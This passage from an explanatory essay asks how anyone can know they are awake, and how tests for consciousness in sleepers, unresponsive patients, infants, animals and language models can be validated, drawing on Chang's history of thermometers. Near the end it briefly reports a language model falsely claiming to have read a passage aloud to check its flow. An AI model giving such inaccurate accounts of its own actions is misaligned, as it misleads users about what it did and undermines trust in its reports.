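These replies would not persuade an ancient Pyrrhonist, because each begins from beliefs that people hold when they take themselves to be awake. Moore is surer that his pencil exists than he is of any philosophical premise, but Descartes was also sure, while asleep in bed, that he was sitting by the fire. Reliabilists who say that waking perception is reliable learned this by using it. Nobody has given the independent reason that the Pyrrhonists asked for. Wright points out that a sceptic needs only a draw, so the Pyrrhonist has to show only that the dispute is undecided, not that waking beliefs are false.

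Leite argues, on Austin's behalf, that people need independent evidence for a belief only when they have a reason to doubt it. For example, someone who learns that a friend is a habitual liar needs independent evidence before believing the friend's stories. But if someone suggested that anyone with a brunet parent is hopeless at perceiving things and weighing evidence, people with a brunet parent would dismiss the suggestion at once, using the very abilities it calls into question. Leite thinks they would be right to do so, because there is no reason to believe it.

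Dreaming is a harder case than either of these because, by Westerhoff's count, about one conscious moment in eleven is a dream. Austin would want a more specific reason to think that one is dreaming. People sometimes make mistakes in arithmetic, but that alone is no reason to think a particular sum contains one. Leite says it isn't obvious whether people in ordinary conditions have any reason to think they are dreaming.

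One in eleven seems too high to dismiss the way one dismisses the brunet parent. But anyone who takes that figure seriously has accepted that somebody was awake to measure sleep. They can also use what people know about how dreams differ from waking life, which is how Schwitzgebel became 99.9% confident that he was awake. Pyrrhonists who refuse to rely on any of this are consistent, and nobody can argue them out of their position from premises they accept, but they have no evidence that they are dreaming.

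### Somebody else's wakefulness and one's own

Wright found a problem with his idea of unearned justification. Suppose he says "I am not now dreaming" and you say "Wright is not now dreaming". The two statements are true in exactly the same circumstances. Yours is an ordinary empirical claim, which you can check by talking to him or attaching electrodes to his head. It is puzzling that his should need no evidence.

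This may be partly because he can't use your evidence the way you can. You need only the everyday assumption that you are awake. If he relies on your observations, he has to assume that he isn't dreaming you.

The findings of sleep laboratories are claims about other people. One finding is that some people can signal during REM sleep that they know they are dreaming. This could have turned out to be false, and researchers can check it by repeating the experiment. They can also check whether a colleague was awake. If they suspect that a technician fell asleep and dreamt the last hour of his scoring, they can compare his notes with the recording or ask someone else to score it.

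They can settle the question about the technician because they aren't doubting the recording, the second scorer and their own memory at the same time. Someone who doubts everything at once has no evidence left to use, so no observation can show them that they are awake. A sleep researcher can use data to answer the question "How do you know that dreamers ever realise they are dreaming?" If she is then asked "And how do you know that you aren't dreaming the data?", she is in no worse a position to answer than a chemist.

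## What does the dreaming case show about tests for experience in general?

A sleep researcher has as much right as a chemist to assume that she is awake, but she can't check a dream report against the dream itself the way a chemist can check one thermometer against another. Anyone who wants to find out whether an unresponsive patient, a newborn or an octopus has experiences faces the same problem.

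Researchers normally validate a test by trying it on cases whose answer they already know. For example, they can try a pregnancy test on women whose pregnancies later become obvious. But only whoever has an experience can observe it directly. This hardly matters in everyday life because, as Michel notes in *The Old and New Criterion Problems*, we find out what people see by asking them. It matters when somebody can't answer, or when there is reason to doubt the answer.

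In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) use "C-test" for any test of whether a person, animal or machine is having experiences. They regard validating these tests as the toughest challenge. If researchers had an independent way of telling who was conscious, they wouldn't need a C-test.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described the difficulty in 2002. Even if researchers find brain activity that always accompanies people's reports of experience, it can confirm those reports only if it is an accurate sign of experience. Goldman asked how anyone could establish that without relying on reports. His earlier paper *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* discussed the traditional rule that scientific evidence must come from methods that different investigators can all use. This rule seems to exclude introspection, people's observation of their own experience,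 but psychologists regularly rely on introspection.

### How thermometers became better than hands

The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang has shown that early attempts to measure temperature faced a similar circular problem. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each used their own standard, according to NYU lecture notes on Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*. Makers could mark the scale at fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, but they would already need a good thermometer to know that water always boils at the same temperature.

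The choice of liquid raised the same problem. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all read 0 in ice and 100 in steam but give different readings in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, according to NYU's notes. The best liquid is the one that expands evenly as the temperature rises, but nobody could find out which liquid did that without already knowing the temperature.

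In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, Michel describes how researchers got out of this circle. They compared the first instruments with their own sensations of hot and cold. They knew these sensations were often inaccurate but had no reason to think they were wrong most of the time, so they could place a little trust in an instrument that matched their sensations in ordinary cases.

Researchers then looked for cases in which sensation must be wrong. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, but it can't be both. The instrument gives a single reading, so it is as good as the hand where the hand is reliable and better where it isn't. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains, inquirers start from an imperfect position and use their results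 to correct it. Barwich and Chang (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that tests of the senses, such as smell tests, can improve in the same way.

Dream researchers used people's reports to establish a physiological sign of dreaming, then used better reports to correct it. Windt recounts that in 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman woke people during rapid eye movements and obtained detailed dream reports from 20 of 27 awakenings. Early researchers believed sleepers who reported no dream, so they took REM sleep to be the dreaming stage until answers to broader questions showed otherwise.

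But dream research hasn't reached the stage at which instruments can correct reports of dreaming. Recordings can show that a sleeper who thinks she has been awake was asleep, but none is yet good enough to show that she is wrong when she says, immediately after waking, that she was or wasn't dreaming.

### Can an instrument correct the witness?

Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, explains why that stage is harder to reach for experience than for temperature. The bucket test works because the water has one temperature, so the sensations in the two hands contradict each other. Reports of experience seldom do. If one person woken from N2 sleep reports a dream and another reports none, both may be right, because experience differs between people and, in the same person, from night to night. In the bucket test, one sensation also discredited the other,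 so nobody had to trust the thermometer over a sensation that nothing else contradicted.

He calls one resulting difficulty the primacy worry. People know from introspection that having useful information about a thing usually goes with experiencing it. Every other measure of experience would then get its authority from introspection, so it is unclear how any of them could overrule it. The arbitrariness worry is that choosing between a report and conflicting behaviour is a matter of taste.

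Both worries arise in blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the part of the brain that first receives signals from the eyes. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they can often point to things there or identify them. Some researchers conclude that these people process visual information unconsciously. Others think they have faint experiences they don't acknowledge.

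Michel thinks researchers can make progress without a perfect standard, using two principles that are true in most cases:

- The better someone can pick up information about a thing, the more likely they are to be conscious of it.
- People can usually tell whether they are conscious of something.

When a large picture of a squirrel appears on a screen for three seconds, people detect it and say they saw it, so performance and reports agree. In blindsight they conflict, and Michel uses the second principle to argue for trusting the reports. A method of collecting reports that matches performance in easy cases and respects the second principle would then be more accurate than performance alone. Michel doesn't claim that anyone has completed this calibration, only that nothing special about consciousness prevents it.

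Mckilliam replies that siding with the reports in blindsight assumes what is in dispute. He would settle conflicts by looking for the best explanation of all the evidence. Sometimes this is easy. People with Anton syndrome have lost much or all of their sight through brain damage, but they deny it and describe scenes they can't see, and nobody believes them.

His main example is mental imagery. People with aphantasia say that they see nothing in their mind's eye. Researchers have found three physical differences that match these reports:

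- When one eye sees a red grid and the other a green one, people see the two colours in turn. Imagining green beforehand makes it likelier that green appears first, but this effect was almost absent in aphantasics.
- Frightening stories raise most people's skin conductance, a sign of arousal, more than they raise that of aphantasics, although frightening pictures affect both groups about equally.
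- Imagining something bright changes the size of most people's pupils, but not those of aphantasics.

Suppose someone claims to have vivid images but shows none of these effects, and nobody can find a fault in the experiments. Mckilliam thinks the best explanation may be that this person is wrong about their own experience. This is a good answer to the primacy worry, because the physical measures get their authority from introspection in general, so they can still count against one person's introspection when it differs from everybody else's.

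The opposite case, in which someone reports no images but shows all three effects, is harder to interpret. The person might have overlooked their images, or their imagery might be unconscious. Mckilliam argues that if the second explanation is right, the population should include a further group of people who can use imagery only unconsciously. But people who overlook their images and people whose images are unconscious would perform much the same on these three tests. Dream researchers face the same difficulty when a sleeper reports nothing.

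### What dream researchers had to work with

Dream researchers had four kinds of evidence. Their participants undoubtedly have experiences when awake. A sleeper who lay motionless could say a minute later what she had been experiencing. Lucid dreamers could signal during the dream. The recordings broadly agreed with the reports and the signals.

Each kind of evidence has its weaknesses, but the combination is persuasive because the different kinds could have conflicted and mostly didn't. If a lucid dreamer hadn't been dreaming, it would be an odd coincidence for her eye signal, the recording of REM sleep around it and her report on waking to fit together.

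Few of these advantages remain in the cases where a test is most needed.

| | Sleepers | Unresponsive patients | Infants | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known capacity for experience | Yes, from their waking life | Before the injury, but perhaps no longer | Certain only later in life | Disputed, especially for species unlike humans |
| Reports soon afterwards | Seconds after waking | Only from those who recover, often much later | None | None |
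| Signals during the state | Eye signals from lucid dreamers | Brain activity on command, in some patients | No agreed signal | Trained responses, but no agreement about what they mean |
| Physiology that agrees with reports | Yes, imperfectly | Known from healthy brains, applied to injured ones | Known from adults, applied to developing brains | Known from humans, applied to other kinds of brain |

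### Patients who can't answer

After a severe brain injury, some people open their eyes and have periods of wakefulness but do nothing that suggests they are aware. Doctors call this unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly the vegetative state. Doctors describe others as minimally conscious because they show slight but clear signs of awareness, such as obeying an instruction. But a patient who understands an instruction may be unable to move.

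In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues published a test for such patients that doesn't require them to move. Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, describe how it works:

1. Healthy people lie in a brain scanner and imagine playing tennis. This activates the supplementary motor area, a region that helps to plan movements.
2. They then imagine walking through their own home. This activates the hippocampus, which is important for finding one's way.
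3. The researchers put the patient in the scanner and give the same two instructions.
4. The patient passes if the brain's response to each instruction is similar enough to that of the healthy people.

To produce the right pattern each time, a patient presumably has to hear the instruction, understand it, remember it and act on it. Researchers call this covert command-following because nobody can see the patient doing anything. It resembles a lucid dreamer's eye signal, because in both cases an apparently unresponsive person follows an instruction using something they still control. Such findings show that some patients have signs of awareness that don't show in their behaviour, which is one reason why doctors often misdiagnose them, as Comșa (2026) notes in *AI and Consciousness*.

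Unlike the dreamer, the patient can't wake up and confirm what the signal meant. The word "tennis" might set off the activity automatically, as a familiar voice might. To rule this out, researchers can check that the activity lasts as long as the patient is supposed to be imagining, and that merely hearing the word doesn't produce it in healthy people.

Epilepsy raises another doubt about whether following commands shows consciousness. During absence seizures, in which people briefly seem to lose awareness, some still obey simple commands such as clenching a fist. Bayne and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether these people are completely unconscious, and that clenching a fist is a well-practised movement, unlike imagining a game of tennis on request. They defend the scanner test by arguing that doctors already accept visible command-following as evidence of consciousness, so they should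 also accept command-following that only a scanner can detect. This is reasonable, but it relies on the bedside test without showing that the bedside test is right.

Failing the test is much weaker evidence than passing it, because a conscious patient may fail if they are deaf, can no longer understand speech, or are too tired to concentrate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of conscious patients pass and 1% of unconscious ones do. If the chance that a patient is conscious starts at 50%, passing raises it to 96%, while failing lowers it only to 43%.

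Dreamers show how badly a test that relies on answering questions can miss experience. In the four-country study, non-lucid sleepers in REM sleep hardly ever answered a question, so such a test would have detected experience in almost none of them. Yet most people woken from REM sleep report an experience.

Researchers can also test patients without giving instructions. They may play a film and see whether the patient's brain activity tracks the plot as it does in healthy people, or present a bad smell and see whether the patient sniffs less. Negro and Mudrik single out the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is, because it predicts very well which patients will recover consciousness.

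A patient's recovery is the closest equivalent to a sleeper's report on waking, but it is a less reliable check on whether the patient was conscious during a test. A patient may be unconscious when tested and recover later, or be conscious when tested and die without recovering. A recovered patient who doesn't remember the test may still have experienced it and forgotten, as people forget most of their dreams.

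### Infants and animals

Newborns can't follow instructions, so researchers look for responses that don't depend on language. In one test, they play several series of tones in which the last tone differs from the rest, then one in which all the tones are the same. The missing odd tone will surprise someone who has picked up the pattern, and their brain produces a characteristic electrical response about 300 milliseconds later.

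Researchers developed this test for unresponsive adults and have since used it on fetuses. It may well show that a fetus can detect a pattern. But the evidence linking this ability to experience comes from adults, who can say whether they noticed the odd series. Theories of consciousness offer little help because, according to Comșa, they place its beginning anywhere from a few weeks into pregnancy to some time after birth. And unlike a sleeper, the child will never be able to tell us later whether it experienced anything.

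Researchers have built tests for animals around choices. Negro and Mudrik describe one in which an animal does a task of varying difficulty and can decline to try. If it declines mainly when the task is hard, it may be monitoring its own uncertainty. In another, the animal can get more food by putting up with an unpleasantly hot dispenser. An animal that weighs the heat against the amount of food seems to be doing more than recoiling by reflex.

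The most careful test for conscious sight in animals compares how the same animal responds to long and brief cues. A cue appears on the side opposite the coming reward. If the cue is visible for long enough, the animal can learn to look the other way. If the cue flashes too briefly to be seen consciously, the animal can't learn this. Because people perform in opposite ways depending on whether they consciously see a cue, the same reversal in an animal suggests that it has both conscious and unconscious sight. This reasoning assumes that the difference has the same cause in animals as in people.

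The philosopher Liz Irvine argued in 2020 that even the tiny roundworm *C. elegans* passes one of the choice tests, in which an animal weighs food against discomfort. She concluded that the test is invalid, because the worm is too simple to be conscious. Negro and Mudrik object that this is circular, since researchers wanted to use the test to find out which animals are conscious. They would let intuition rule out a test that classed spoons as conscious, but not decide disputed cases, and whether roundworms are conscious is disputed.

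### Extending a test one population at a time

Bayne and colleagues propose judging C-tests by two rates. *Sensitivity* is the proportion of conscious subjects who pass, or the hit rate. *Specificity* is the proportion of unconscious subjects who fail, so a test with high specificity has a low false-alarm rate. They add a third measure, which is how confident people can reasonably be in estimates of these rates. Both rates depend on the population, so a test that works well in adults may work badly in other groups.

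Trace conditioning, a test of learning, illustrates this. A signal such as a tone comes before an event such as a puff of air to the eye, with a short gap between them. Some researchers argue that people learn the connection only if they are conscious of it, and that animals that can learn it must therefore be conscious too. Suppose 90% of adults who are conscious of the tones learn the connection, and 5% of those who aren't do. All the numbers here are invented, and each calculation starts from an even chance.

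| Who learns the connection | Pass rate if conscious | Pass rate if not conscious | Chance of being conscious after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| A fish, if unconscious fish are like unconscious adults | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| A fish, if unconscious fish often learn it anyway | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| A fish, if the last two cases are equally likely | 90% | 32.5% (the average) | 73% |

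The fish has done just what the adult did, but its success is weaker evidence because nobody knows how well fish can learn without experience. Testing a thousand more fish would show how many pass, but not how many of those that pass are conscious. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel finds Michel's criticism of the step from human to animal learning convincing.

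Bayne and colleagues give three reasons for caution about filling the gap with a theory of what consciousness requires. Researchers take at least 22 theories seriously, most of those theories are about adult humans, and testing a theory requires knowing who is conscious. The third reason involves a circularity that Chang found in the history of measurement, where, as NYU's notes quote him, observations depend on the theories they are supposed to justify.

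Bayne and colleagues therefore recommend an approach like the one that produced good thermometers. It assumes that consciousness is a *natural kind*, a category that exists in nature whether or not people find it useful, as gold does. If it is, the signs of consciousness should tend to occur together, because they have a common cause. Researchers would then proceed as follows:

1. They try several tests on healthy adults, who can say what they are experiencing, and keep the tests that agree with the reports and with one another.
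2. They apply these tests to a neighbouring population, such as unresponsive patients, perhaps adding a new test that makes sense only there.
3. They check which tests still agree, and trust those more and the others less. This may also change their opinion of how good the tests were in healthy adults.
4. They take the revised set of tests to the next population out.

Bayne and colleagues suggest that people who are asleep or sedated may be among the groups closest to waking adults, and sleepers are an excellent first group for extending a test of experience beyond waking adults. They are as unresponsive as many patients, but researchers can wake them and ask whether they were dreaming, and so can know that a test which misses dreamers is missing experience. Researchers using the perturbational complexity index, for example, compare patients with people who are awake or dreaming, so they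 don't mistake being cut off from the outside world for being unconscious.

After that, it is less clear who comes next. A newborn baby is closer to an adult human by evolutionary descent than an adult octopus is, but the octopus may be closer in what it can do. Bayne and colleagues would let research on consciousness settle the order, so researchers have to begin before they know it.

Agreement between tests of experience also has a limit that agreement between thermometers didn't have, since anyone could put a thermometer and a hand into the same water. Researchers choose every test because it works in adult humans, so the tests may keep agreeing about whether a creature resembles an adult human and miss a very different kind of experience. Negro and Mudrik accept that some of this bias is unavoidable. In an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can we measure consciousness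 with Dr Tim Bayne*, Bayne says the ideal test would be like a thermometer one could point at any substance. His own proposal is much more modest, since researchers would still have to show that a test that has worked in patients is reliable in infants.

Language models can be asked whether they have experiences, but Comșa argues that their answers are poor evidence either way. Developers train these systems to imitate human writing, including writing about experience, and then often adjust what the systems say about their own consciousness. One system, for example, claimed to have read a passage aloud to check how it flowed. A dream report is good evidence because the best explanation of it is that the sleeper had the experience, whereas imitation of human writing is enough to explain the machine's report. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed training a system on text that never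 discusses consciousness and seeing whether it raises the subject by itself, but this test is still hypothetical. Researchers can also examine how a system works, but their conclusions depend heavily on their theory of consciousness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) calculated probabilities that current language models are conscious ranging from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions, and they warn against treating that range as an estimate.

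### Passing every test without feeling anything

A sceptic can accept all the results and still say that the tests show only that a subject can tell things apart, follow an instruction, learn a pattern or give a report, not that the subject has experiences. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what it is like to have an experience. *Locating Consciousness* argues that what it is like to taste a mango or dream of a blue lake isn't open to shared observation or measurement. On this view, a C-test detects access consciousness, and researchers have to assume that phenomenal consciousness comes with it.

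Negro and Mudrik compare inferring experience from access to inferring fire from smoke. The inference is good if access and experience usually occur together, and even Block thinks they do. But some researchers believe that people experience more than they can report. If so, tests based on access would miss some experience.

Philosophers take this point further by imagining zombies, beings that work exactly as humans do but have no inner experience. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) presents them as a challenge to the idea that experience affects what people do. A zombie would wake up and describe a dream, sweep its eyes left and right twice and answer "8 minus 6", so no test that relies on behaviour or brain activity could show that it lacked experience.

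This shows that no C-test can prove that somebody has experiences, but that is as true of a friend at breakfast as of a patient in a scanner. Dream research manages without such proof by asking which explanation best fits the evidence. The zombie hypothesis fits any evidence, so no evidence counts for or against it. The doubt about fish is more serious because researchers have a definite alternative, that fish learn the connection without experience, just as people do many things without experience.

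The gap between abilities and experience is also easier to see in dreaming than in zombies, because dreams really occur. A person in a vivid, non-lucid dream may fail every test of responding to the outside world and still be terrified. In blindsight, people respond correctly to things they say they don't see. Researchers who judged experience only by responses would be wrong about the dreamer. They would also be wrong about people with blindsight if, as most researchers think, those people have no visual experience of the things they respond to.

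A positive result would not show what the experience is like either. Negro and Mudrik compare a C-test to checking whether a car's engine is running, whatever mode the car is in. If a motionless patient had a high perturbational complexity score, doctors would have good reason to think that she was experiencing something, but she might be listening to her visitors or dreaming. If she also imagined playing tennis when they asked her to, they would know that she had heard them, but she might have heard them in a dream, as the dreamers who answered sums did.
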